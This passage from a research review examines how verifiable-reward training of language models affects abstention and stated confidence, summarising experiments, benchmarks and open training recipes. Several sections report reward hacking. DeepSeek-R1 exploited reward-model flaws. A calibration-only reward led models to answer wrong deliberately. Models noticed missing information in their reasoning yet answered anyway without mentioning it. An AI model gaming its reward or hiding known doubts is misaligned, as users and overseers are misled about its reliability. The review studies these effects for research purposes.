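Qwen's filter is stricter about guesses. It removes responses with wrong answers and those that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning", which would include some correct guesses. This should make the model less likely to imitate open guessing, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead. A guess with plausible reasoning would probably also pass the filter.

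### Checking the answer

Format rules specify where the model should put its answer, such as in a box or between tags. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, which allows only the final answer between the tags. A second prompt, for training a model to answer directly, also forbids any preamble or explanation, which leaves little room for a caveat.

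A model can abstain by writing "I don't know" in the answer box, but the verifier scores that like any other answer that doesn't match the reference. For programming problems, a compiler runs the submitted code on test cases, and a reply without code fails them.

Format rules can penalize an abstention, but only for its formatting. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training gave the format reward the same weight as the accuracy reward. An "I don't know" without the required reasoning tags would lose the format reward and score below a wrong answer that had them. If both responses had the tags, they would score the same.

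Tulu 3's checker for school maths problems extracts the last number in the response. If the correct answer is 24, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 24" would earn the full 10 points, the same as a confident 24. For exactly half of Tulu 3's 29,946 prompts, the checker tests only whether the response obeys a constraint in the instruction, so an abstention that obeyed the constraint would earn full marks. Even this early RLVR recipe therefore left abstention unrewarded only where the verifier compared answers.

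### Discarding problems and cutting off responses

DAPO replaces problems on which all samples fail or all succeed. This sped up training, and adding it as the last of several changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. Under a right/wrong reward, the all-fail problems would have produced no update, so dropping them removes no training signal in favor of abstention. But they are the problems on which a developer could most usefully teach a model to abstain. Every remaining problem has at least one correct sample, so training makes any abstention sampled alongside it less likely.

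Under the published recipes, training pushes directly against abstention only when the model samples both an abstention and a correct answer to the same problem. This supports a narrower claim than Ravikumar's, which is that right/wrong rewards select against declining to answer "across the entire training distribution".

*Learning from Hard Prompts* gives more weight to correct responses on hard problems, meaning those the model rarely answers correctly. Lucky guesses also get the extra weight, though they should be uncommon here because the answers are integers. The same change would be riskier with multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess.

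Responses also have a maximum length, and developers differ on how to score those that exceed it. Tulu 3 deducts 10 points from a response that doesn't end. DeepScaleR gives 0 to an improperly formatted answer, which would include a response cut off before the boxed answer. Its limit was about 8,000 tokens for the first 1,040 steps. DAPO reports that penalizing these responses added noise, because their reasoning might have been sound. Ignoring them in training raised AIME accuracy from 30% to 36%.

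DAPO's final version uses a gradual length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 1 point at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point, so it earns +0.5 if correct and −1.5 if wrong. A short "I don't know" earns −1, which is better than a long wrong answer. But a short guess also avoids the length penalty and might be correct, so the rule encourages the model to stop early but not to abstain.

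Qwen3 handles the limit differently when people use the model. If its reasoning reaches a length set by the user, the system inserts an instruction to give its solution now. The system is therefore designed to produce an answer from unfinished reasoning, although the developers didn't train the model specifically for this.

### When the majority supplies the answer

The recipes in the table rely on reference answers or tests. A developer without them could treat the most common answer in a group of samples as correct. Suppose a model is asked how many divisors 360 has, and nine of 16 samples answer 18, five give the correct answer of 24, and two answer "I don't know". The nine wrong responses would earn 1 and the rest 0. Training would then favor a shared mistake over abstention, which is worse than favoring a correct answer over it. If "I don't know" were the most common reply, this method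 would reward it, even on problems the model could solve.

*CoVerRL* (2026) addresses what its subtitle calls the "consensus trap" by training the model to both produce and verify solutions. When the researchers removed the verifier's reasoning, it became less accurate, and its outputs shrank within 100 steps from over 500 tokens to little more than a verdict.

### Choosing the finished model

The Tulu team reports testing its smaller model every 100 training steps and keeping the version that did best on MATH and IFEval. MATH gives no credit for "I don't know", and IFEval checks only whether a response follows the constraints in its instructions. Choosing a version by its MATH score is a documented case of the selection that Kalai and colleagues describe, though in an open research project rather than a commercial laboratory.

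### Recipes that do reward abstention

Some of the same developers encourage a form of abstention outside the reasoning stage. To train DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had a language model compare 66,000 pairs of responses to general questions, with instructions to favour asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. DeepSeek used the resulting reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Qwen3's general stage includes a reward meant to reduce hallucination when the model answers from retrieved documents. K2-Horizon had an expert trained for instruction following with abstention.

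Other recipes include abstention in the verifiable reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) altered some of DeepScaleR's problems to make them unanswerable and instructed the model in every prompt to box "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward is 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable problem and 0 for abstaining on an answerable one. They report that training this way largely restored abstention on unanswerable problems, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

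This reward teaches a model to notice missing information, but not to admit that a solvable problem is too hard, since that still earns no reward. The data are also harder to produce than ordinary problems. In a sample that Shi and colleagues checked, the model they chose to alter the problems had failed about 13% of the time, for example by leaving a problem solvable.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses the same kind of paired problems and also rewards a useful clarification after the model abstains. Its developers first fine-tune the model to abstain and clarify, so that reinforcement learning has some abstentions to reinforce. Mohamadi and colleagues propose a ternary reward that also covers solvable problems, and they tell the model in the prompt that it may abstain.

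Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often, which may help explain why ordinary recipes avoid it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a small model on school maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. No run collapsed into abstention if this accuracy times the reward for a correct answer exceeded the reward for abstaining. When the reward for abstaining was large enough, every run ended with the model answering at most a fifth of the problems. If a correct answer earns 1, the safe limit on the abstention reward for this model is about 0.7. A developer who set that reward at 0.75 to demand 75% confidence would therefore risk a model that abstains on almost everything, including problems it can solve.

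### What commercial developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the reward functions for their leading models. Sarch and colleagues note that the strongest visual reasoning models come from proprietary training with undisclosed reward designs. Published reports can be incomplete too. The DAPO team's first attempt with ordinary GRPO scored 30% on the AIME, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model of the same size, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details.

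Claims that commercial training gives no reward for "I don't know" are therefore inferences from open recipes and from how the finished models behave. That behaviour varies even within one company. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, for example, abstain at different rates. OpenAI may have changed the reward between the two models, or it may have kept a right/wrong reward for reasoning and taught abstention at another stage. The abstention rates alone don't show which.

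## Controlled training experiments: abstention and confidence under different rewards

Released models differ in data, size and algorithm as well as in reward, so comparing their abstention rates can't show the effect of the reward. In a controlled experiment, researchers train copies of one model and vary only the reward or the mix of problems. Several groups ran such experiments in 2025 and 2026 on open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their results are the most direct evidence that rewards change abstention and stated confidence, though few of the experiments isolate the reward completely.

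### Abstention after training on solvable problems

The theory did not settle whether right/wrong training on problems a model can solve also removes abstention on problems that nobody can solve. Shi and colleagues tested this in their work on what they call the "hallucination tax". They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems from DeepScaleR's collection, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Two models had no instruction tuning (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B), and two had been instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

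They then measured abstention on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems from UMWP, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. All four models abstained less after ordinary training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards.

According to the paper's abstract, training could reduce refusal by more than 80%. This must mean a relative fall, such as from 10% to below 2%, because the models' average abstention rates started at 20% or less. The right/wrong reward worsened a problem that mostly existed already. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to abstain on 70% of the UMWP problems before this training and on 92% after it.

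A second set of runs replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares these runs with ordinary training. The last two columns are simple averages over five sets of solvable maths problems.

| Starting model | UMWP abstention, ordinary | UMWP abstention, 10% mix | SelfAware abstention, ordinary | SelfAware abstention, 10% mix | Maths accuracy, ordinary | Maths accuracy, 10% mix |
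|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |

Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable greatly increased abstention in the three larger models and lowered their accuracy by two to four points. The smallest model barely responded to this mix and abstained reliably only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. A 1% mix had little effect on any of the models. The two instruction-tuned models often learned to abstain within the first 50 training steps, which suggests that they could already detect many of the gaps in the problems and that training mainly gave them an incentive to report those gaps.

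About 13% of the altered problems in the sample mentioned earlier were faulty, so some labels were wrong. The two researchers who checked the sample agreed only moderately (0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the same share of the altered training problems was still solvable, training on the 10% mix would have penalized the model for solving about 1.3% of all its training problems. This may account for part of the lost accuracy.

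The scoring also counted only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box as abstaining, so a model that wrote "not enough information" there would have failed. The results therefore partly measure whether a model follows a formatting instruction.

The 99% abstention rate on SelfAware can't support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that training on maths taught the models to recognize the limits of their knowledge in general. None of the eight test sets contains answerable factual questions, so they can't reveal whether the models refuse those too. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except maths would score just as well.

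### When a right/wrong reward improves abstention

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that training with a reward for accuracy alone improved abstention, which looks like the opposite result. They used GRPO to train three reasoning models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They trained each model with the accuracy reward as a comparison for the reward they mainly studied, which discourages further reasoning once a model has identified missing information and also improved abstention.

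The models were tested on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. With the accuracy-only reward, the 4-billion-parameter models' abstention rate rose from 46% to 73% on unanswerable questions that were subjective or had a false premise. On the other unanswerable questions, it rose from 69% to 85%.

The difference from the first experiment comes from the training set. About 60% of its questions were unanswerable, and the reward counted abstaining on them as correct. The prompt also warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if it was. A model that always abstained would have averaged 0.6 points per question, compared with 0.28 for a model that never abstained and got 70% of the answerable questions right.

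This result therefore doesn't contradict the grading-incentive account. The 10% mix in Shi and colleagues' experiment also used a reward of 1 or 0 and also increased abstention. A right/wrong reward removes abstention when it is combined with problems on which abstaining is never correct, as in most published recipes.

Accuracy on answerable questions fell as abstention rose, from 64% to 56% in the subjective and false-premise group and from 72% to 69% elsewhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the same language model to judge abstention during training and in the final test, so some of the improvement might come from learning phrases that this judge accepts.

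### Stated confidence under a right/wrong reward

Unlike those two experiments, one by Damani and colleagues measured how confident the models said they were. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with either a right/wrong reward or their own reward for accuracy and honest confidence. The training used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the relevant paragraphs, and another third lacked both. A correct guess still earned the full reward when the text didn't support any answer.

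The table reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
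|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for accuracy and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The right/wrong reward improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it on the other datasets because of how accuracy changed. If a model stated 100% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would equal its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC would be 0.5. The right/wrong model, which got 37% of the HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others wrong, fits this description on both sets, so it must have stated nearly full confidence almost every time.

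Calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence before training can't have been above about 93%. Training therefore seems to have raised stated confidence by at least 7 points. The gap still narrowed on HotpotQA, because accuracy there rose by 23 points, but it widened on other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed. Training on maths problems produced the same pattern, with calibration error falling from 0.39 to 0.26 on maths and rising from 0.45 to 0.49 on other tasks.

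This is evidence of a side effect that couldn't be calculated from the reward. But the effect was small compared with the model's existing overconfidence, and with an AUROC of 0.54, there was little useful information for training to destroy.

The increase also depended on the prompt. When the researchers prompted the right/wrong model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the other datasets was 0.39, about the same as before training. This model's training had not included stating confidence, so its constant near-certainty may partly be due to the unfamiliar format.

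Damani and colleagues also say that right/wrong rewards often increase the rate of incorrect answers in other domains, but in their results, average accuracy outside HotpotQA was slightly higher after training than before.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, avoided the problem of the unfamiliar format by having their models state a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer during training, whichever reward they received. The researchers compared eight rewards, one of which depended only on correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets and two other small models on some of those datasets.

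The correctness-only reward generally produced the most overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult maths problems, where many badly formatted responses distorted the results.

Models trained with the other rewards were mostly about as accurate as those trained with the correctness-only reward. On the easiest third of BigMath, a maths dataset, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got 95.4% right with the correctness-only reward and 95.3% with the reward Damani and colleagues proposed. On the hardest third, the figures were 32.3% and 31.2%. A developer could therefore have removed much of the overconfidence without losing much accuracy.

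This comparison between rewards shows that a right/wrong reward leaves overconfidence that a different reward would correct. Its main results don't show whether a right/wrong reward adds to overconfidence, because they don't include how overconfident the models were before training. Damani and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that it does, though the increase was modest and varied with the prompt.

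### Changing the penalty for an error

Adding unanswerable problems changes both the data and the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the reward by keeping the problems fixed and changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out which from what the characters say. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 puzzles, each copy with a different penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20). The prompt always allowed the model to answer "I don't know."

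With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained, and it got about 84% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right and about 3% wrong, and abstained on 19.5%. That is six or seven fewer correct answers per hundred puzzles, and about twelve fewer wrong ones. At penalties from 1 to 5, the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles (roughly 60% to 95%) than on easy ones (roughly 5% to 10%).

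The researchers repeated the experiment on the harder problems in MATH with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B:

| Error penalty | Confidence threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and only one correct answer per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the errors, but also about 26 correct answers per hundred problems. The penalty of 10 is better than no penalty only if an error does at least three times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

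In the puzzle experiments, the runs without an error penalty aren't perfect controls. The deduction for bad formatting was half the error penalty, so it disappeared when the penalty was zero, and the researchers changed some other settings to compensate. But abstention also rose with the penalty among the runs that had one, where those other settings were identical. On MATH, the researchers used the same problems to choose the best version of each model and to report its results, which probably makes all the figures look slightly better than they should.

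Mohamadi and colleagues also told eleven leading models the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, without further training. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time on school maths, medical and graduate science questions, even when the stated penalty was 100. This conflicts with Kalai and colleagues' result on SimpleQA, where four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. The questions may explain the difference, since a model might detect gaps in its knowledge of obscure facts more easily than mistakes in its reasoning. Either way, Mohamadi and colleagues' claim that prompts can't override this training is too strong.

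### One model that responds to different thresholds

TruthRL, the ternary-reward method described earlier, combines GRPO with a fixed error penalty of 1, so it trains the model for only one threshold. He et al. instead trained a single model for many thresholds. Each prompt stated a confidence target between 0% and 90%, and the error penalty changed to match it. They trained on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with missing paragraphs.

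As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Copies of the model trained with a right/wrong reward, with TruthRL's fixed penalty, or with an earlier variable-penalty method called Explicit Risk Thresholding changed their behaviour little when the target changed.

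The first two results are unsurprising, since neither reward depended on the target. But Explicit Risk Thresholding used the same kind of prompts and penalties as the successful method, and differed mainly in keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When He and colleagues put this division back into their own method, the abstention rates for different targets became almost identical again.

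At a target of 90%, the penalty for an error is 9 points, and penalties this large can destabilize training. Multiplying every reward by one minus the target reduces that penalty to 0.9 and the reward for a correct answer to 0.1, without changing which choice is best on any question. But the method also failed when the researchers used these smaller rewards from the start, and the model didn't learn to distinguish the targets. It worked when they started with the full rewards and phased in the smaller ones.

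Two rewards with the same optimal behaviour can therefore produce different models. If a penalty fails to reduce guessing, the cause may be the algorithm rather than the model's insensitivity to incentives. Mohamadi et al. had tried to train one adjustable model on MATH, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the stated penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately. He et al. show that a single small model can do considerably better.

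A model can learn to abstain more without learning which of its answers are wrong. He and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the stated target, averaged over ten targets. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the shortfall on the 2024 AIME was 0.22 with right/wrong training and zero with their method. On SimpleQA Verified, their method reduced it only from 0.372 to 0.368.

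The model gave fewer false answers to these factual questions, and its average score, with errors penalized according to the target, improved from −0.31 to −0.13. But the answers it still gave were hardly more likely to be correct than before. Training on maths and reading comprehension made this model answer fewer questions about obscure facts, but did little to improve its ability to pick out the ones it could answer correctly. Many hallucinations involve such facts, so results from maths probably overstate how well penalties would work against hallucinations.

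### Constant abstention and lost practice

A large penalty can also remove useful answers. In the puzzle experiment, a penalty of 20 led the model to abstain on everything. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training at step 80 would have concluded that this penalty was unusable too.

Rewarding calibration can fail in a similar way. In training, Tan and colleagues rewarded some models for calibration but not correctness. A model could get the best possible score, zero, by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence. Accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

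A less extreme version of this reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and doubled the penalty for misstated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability honestly, its average reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a response such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence scores better. On HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs missing, accuracy fell from 21% under the correctness-only reward to 10% under this one. On questions with all the relevant text, it fell less in relative terms, from 63% to 53%. The model abstained mainly where it was likely to fail, as the formula predicts. On a set of difficult maths problems, however, the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on the easier problems.

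Abstention also reduces exploration during training. A model learns to solve a hard problem by trying it and occasionally succeeding, and it can't do that when it abstains. The puzzle model with a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 95% of hard puzzles throughout training, which left it few chances to improve on them.

The loss of accuracy seems small at moderate penalties. When He and colleagues set the target to zero so that their models would answer everything, the smaller model averaged 46.6% accuracy on the eight benchmarks and the larger one averaged 52.4%. The copies trained with a right/wrong reward scored 47.1% and 52.3%.

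The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 could still solve many of the puzzles it had declined, which indicates that many of its abstentions came from caution rather than inability. When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 times, its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right, but it had only one attempt, so comparing the two wouldn't be fair.

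Teaching a model honest confidence by example before reinforcement learning can reduce its accuracy. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before training it on maths with their calibration reward. It had the best calibration of all their maths-trained models, but its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% before any training.

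### From small open models to commercial ones

These experiments can establish that a reward can change behaviour, because the researchers controlled what each copy of a model learned from. Models abstained less when abstaining never earned a reward, more when it did, and more still when errors were penalised more heavily. This happened with several algorithms and with models from several developers, though most were Qwen models.

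The size of the effect is much less certain for commercial models. Results varied even within the small range of model sizes tested, as the 10% mix that greatly changed the 7-billion-parameter models left the 1.5-billion-parameter one almost unchanged. Training was also short, with Shi and colleagues running about 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tan and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to each model. Longer training on more varied problems could make models abstain even less, or it could improve their ability to detect their own errors.

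The abstention experiments also used prompts that explicitly allowed or invited the model to abstain, and people rarely prompt chatbots that way. A model that learns to answer "I don't know" when the prompt permits it might still guess when asked a plain question.

None of the abstention experiments started from a model like GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most SimpleQA questions without being encouraged to, so they can't show how much further right/wrong training would reduce that abstention or how much other training stages could restore it. Tulu 3's published checkpoints from before and after RLVR can be used to test the effect of right/wrong training on a model that has already been through fine-tuning and preference tuning.

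## Comparisons of released models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from Meta, compared 20 released models, including those Tulu 3 checkpoints. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Its best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The two reasoning models behind this figure learned by imitating examples, which makes it weaker evidence about right/wrong rewards. The Tulu 3 models had a separate reinforcement learning stage, which had a much smaller effect on abstention.

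### Six reasons to abstain

The benchmark sorts its questions by why a definite answer would be wrong. These examples are adapted from the paper:

| Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| The question has a false premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| The answer may have changed since training | What is the current audience score of a television series? |
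| The answer is a matter of opinion | Who is the most innovative inventor today? |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? |
| The user's meaning is unclear | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

Pointing out a false premise also counts as abstaining here, even if the model then answers a corrected question. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, because most models rarely abstained on answerable questions.

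Researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. One altered problem asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, with four speeds to choose from. The text no longer gives the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. In its reasoning, the model s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried several lengths, including 5 and 6 metres, and chose 6√2 metres per second without mentioning the missing information in its answer.

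### Where the 24% comes from

The 24% is the average for two pairs of models. Each pair is a reasoning model and the ordinary model its developers started from. The table compares these pairs with the Tulu 3 checkpoints from immediately before and after RLVR.

| Models compared | Training between them | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Imitation of reasoning examples | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
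| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | Imitation of reasoning examples | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before and after RLVR | Reinforcement learning | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| Tulu 3 70B, before and after RLVR | Reinforcement learning | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in the first pair and 28 in the second, an average of 24 points. The relative falls were 30% and 39%.

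Neither fall came after reinforcement learning on the model itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller models on examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, and *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the s1 work as an example of supervised fine-tuning on expert responses. A right/wrong reward might still have contributed indirectly by shaping the model that wrote the examples, but this comparison can't separate that influence from the effect of imitation.

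Abstention sometimes fell without any improvement in answers. On two of the maths sets, Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97% of the solvable problems correctly. Its reasoning version did slightly worse on those problems and abstained much less on the unanswerable ones.

The Tulu 3 comparison isolates the reward stage much better. RLVR lowered recall by about two points in the smaller model and one in the larger, a small part of the ten points that preference tuning had just added in each. Kirichenko and colleagues sampled responses with a single random seed, so differences this small could partly be chance. They hypothesize that rewarding clear-cut answers affects how models handle uncertain questions. The result is consistent with that, but the measured effect is small.

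This recipe could be expected to have a small effect. On half of the prompts, the models were rewarded only for obeying an instruction, which gives no incentive to guess. The developers' post-training data also included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, so the models had seen similar questions. Shi and colleagues found a much larger fall in abstention after training only on competition maths, though they defined abstention more narrowly.

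In 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues extended the comparison to six pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1 families. Each pair had an ordinary version and a reasoning version, and the prompt warned both versions that information might be missing. Overall, the ordinary models did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, a result driven by four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions.

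This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to two models. But the main statistical comparison measures the gap between how well a model answers and how well it abstains, and that gap also widens when a model only gets better at answering. The reasoning versions also differ from the ordinary ones in more than the reward, so the study can't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

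### The judge and the length limit

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each AbstentionBench response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The sample covered the general datasets and included no altered maths or science problems and no responses from reasoning models.

Judging errors that affected both models in a pair equally would usually make the gap between them look smaller. Uneven errors could exaggerate the gap if the judge missed abstentions more often in one kind of response, for example by overlooking a caveat in a long answer. The published accuracy check can't rule this out.

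The length limit may have mattered more for s1.1. The researchers allowed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then stopped it and added "Final Answer:" before the model continued. Fan and colleagues found that the same model's responses averaged 5,024 tokens on school maths problems with a missing number, so the limit probably cut off many chains of reasoning. The added text also encouraged the model to give a definite answer.

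However, cutting reasoning short doesn't by itself explain the low recall. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, longer reasoning generally raised accuracy, while abstention stayed flat on one maths set and fell on another. DeepSeek's distilled model showed a similar pattern, but OpenAI's o1 didn't. On unanswerable science questions, o1's recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high.

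Fan and colleagues also found little abstention when they let chains run much longer. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems and checked by hand that the problems could no longer be solved. Some of their results are:

| Model | Abstained | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0% | 219 |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 5,024 |
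| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 |

The large gap between s1.1 and its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, appears here too, so it doesn't depend on AbstentionBench's judge or length limit. DeepSeek-R1, unlike s1.1, was trained by reinforcement learning with right/wrong rewards, and it rarely abstained. Its responses to the incomplete problems were more than twice as long as its responses to the complete versions. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

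But the study didn't test DeepSeek-R1 before that training, so it can't show how much the reward reduced abstention. And o1 abstained more often than any of the ordinary models in the study, which is evidence against the claim that reasoning training always suppresses abstention.

### Noticing a gap without reporting it

A model that overlooks a missing number needs better detection, but one that detects the gap and answers anyway, as s1.1 did with the ladder question, may need only an incentive to report it. The grading-incentive account predicts the second failure, because a right/wrong reward gives no credit for reporting a missing number.

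Fan and colleagues split the chains of thought of four open reasoning models into steps and used GPT-4o to judge whether each step expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. On the school maths problems, 83% to 100% of the chains contained such a step, depending on the model, usually within the first four steps.

However, doubt in a model's reasoning doesn't always mean it has correctly identified a problem with the question. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also more false alarms. This was especially noticeable for s1.1, which often stops to question its own work. A model can raise the right objection in its reasoning without settling on it.

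Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a stricter test. A chain counted as detecting the gap only if it explicitly recognized a missing or ambiguous condition. Their questions included history and medicine as well as maths. They found the following results before any additional training:

| Outcome on unanswerable questions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
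|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 18.6% | 21.1% |
| Noticed the gap but answered | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Did not notice the gap | 54.7% | 47.1% |

The middle row is the published detection rate minus the published abstention rate. This assumes that every abstaining response had detected the gap, which was true of all 200 that the researchers checked by hand. On this stricter measure, both models detected the gap and answered anyway more often than they abstained, but in most of their failures they didn't detect it.

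Instructions changed how often the models noticed missing information and how often they reported it. When the prompt told them to check first that they had all the necessary information, abstention rose to 52.7% and 65.8%. After noticing a gap, they reported it at least 90% of the time, up from about 40%. Their accuracy on complete questions fell by about three percentage points. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the models approached an ordinary question. Training that never rewarded abstention could produce this habit, but so could imitating examples that nearly always end in an answer.

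In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model recognises a problem as unanswerable, both inside the model and in its text. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on Shi and colleagues' unanswerable maths problems. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. When they failed to, they sometimes invented an answer and sometimes kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

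The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the numerical activity inside the model as it reasoned. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models. This shows that the activity contained information about whether a problem was answerable, but not that the model used this information to choose its response.

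In a second experiment, the researchers monitored the internal activity and steered the model towards abstaining when that activity indicated an unanswerable problem. The smallest Llama model's abstention rate on such problems rose from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point. Steering the model towards abstaining on every problem would probably have lowered accuracy more, so the internal signal seems to have helped distinguish the two kinds of problem.

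"Err knowingly" still overstates the result. The models were less confident in "I don't know" when researchers interrupted chains that would end in failure than when they interrupted chains that would end in abstention. The models may have had only a weak indication that something was wrong, rather than a firm conclusion that they concealed.

### Models released in 2026

Some leading models now reject impossible problems very reliably, at least in mechanics. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of difficult mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models weren't told that any problems might be flawed, but they had to label each response "solved" or "cannot solve".

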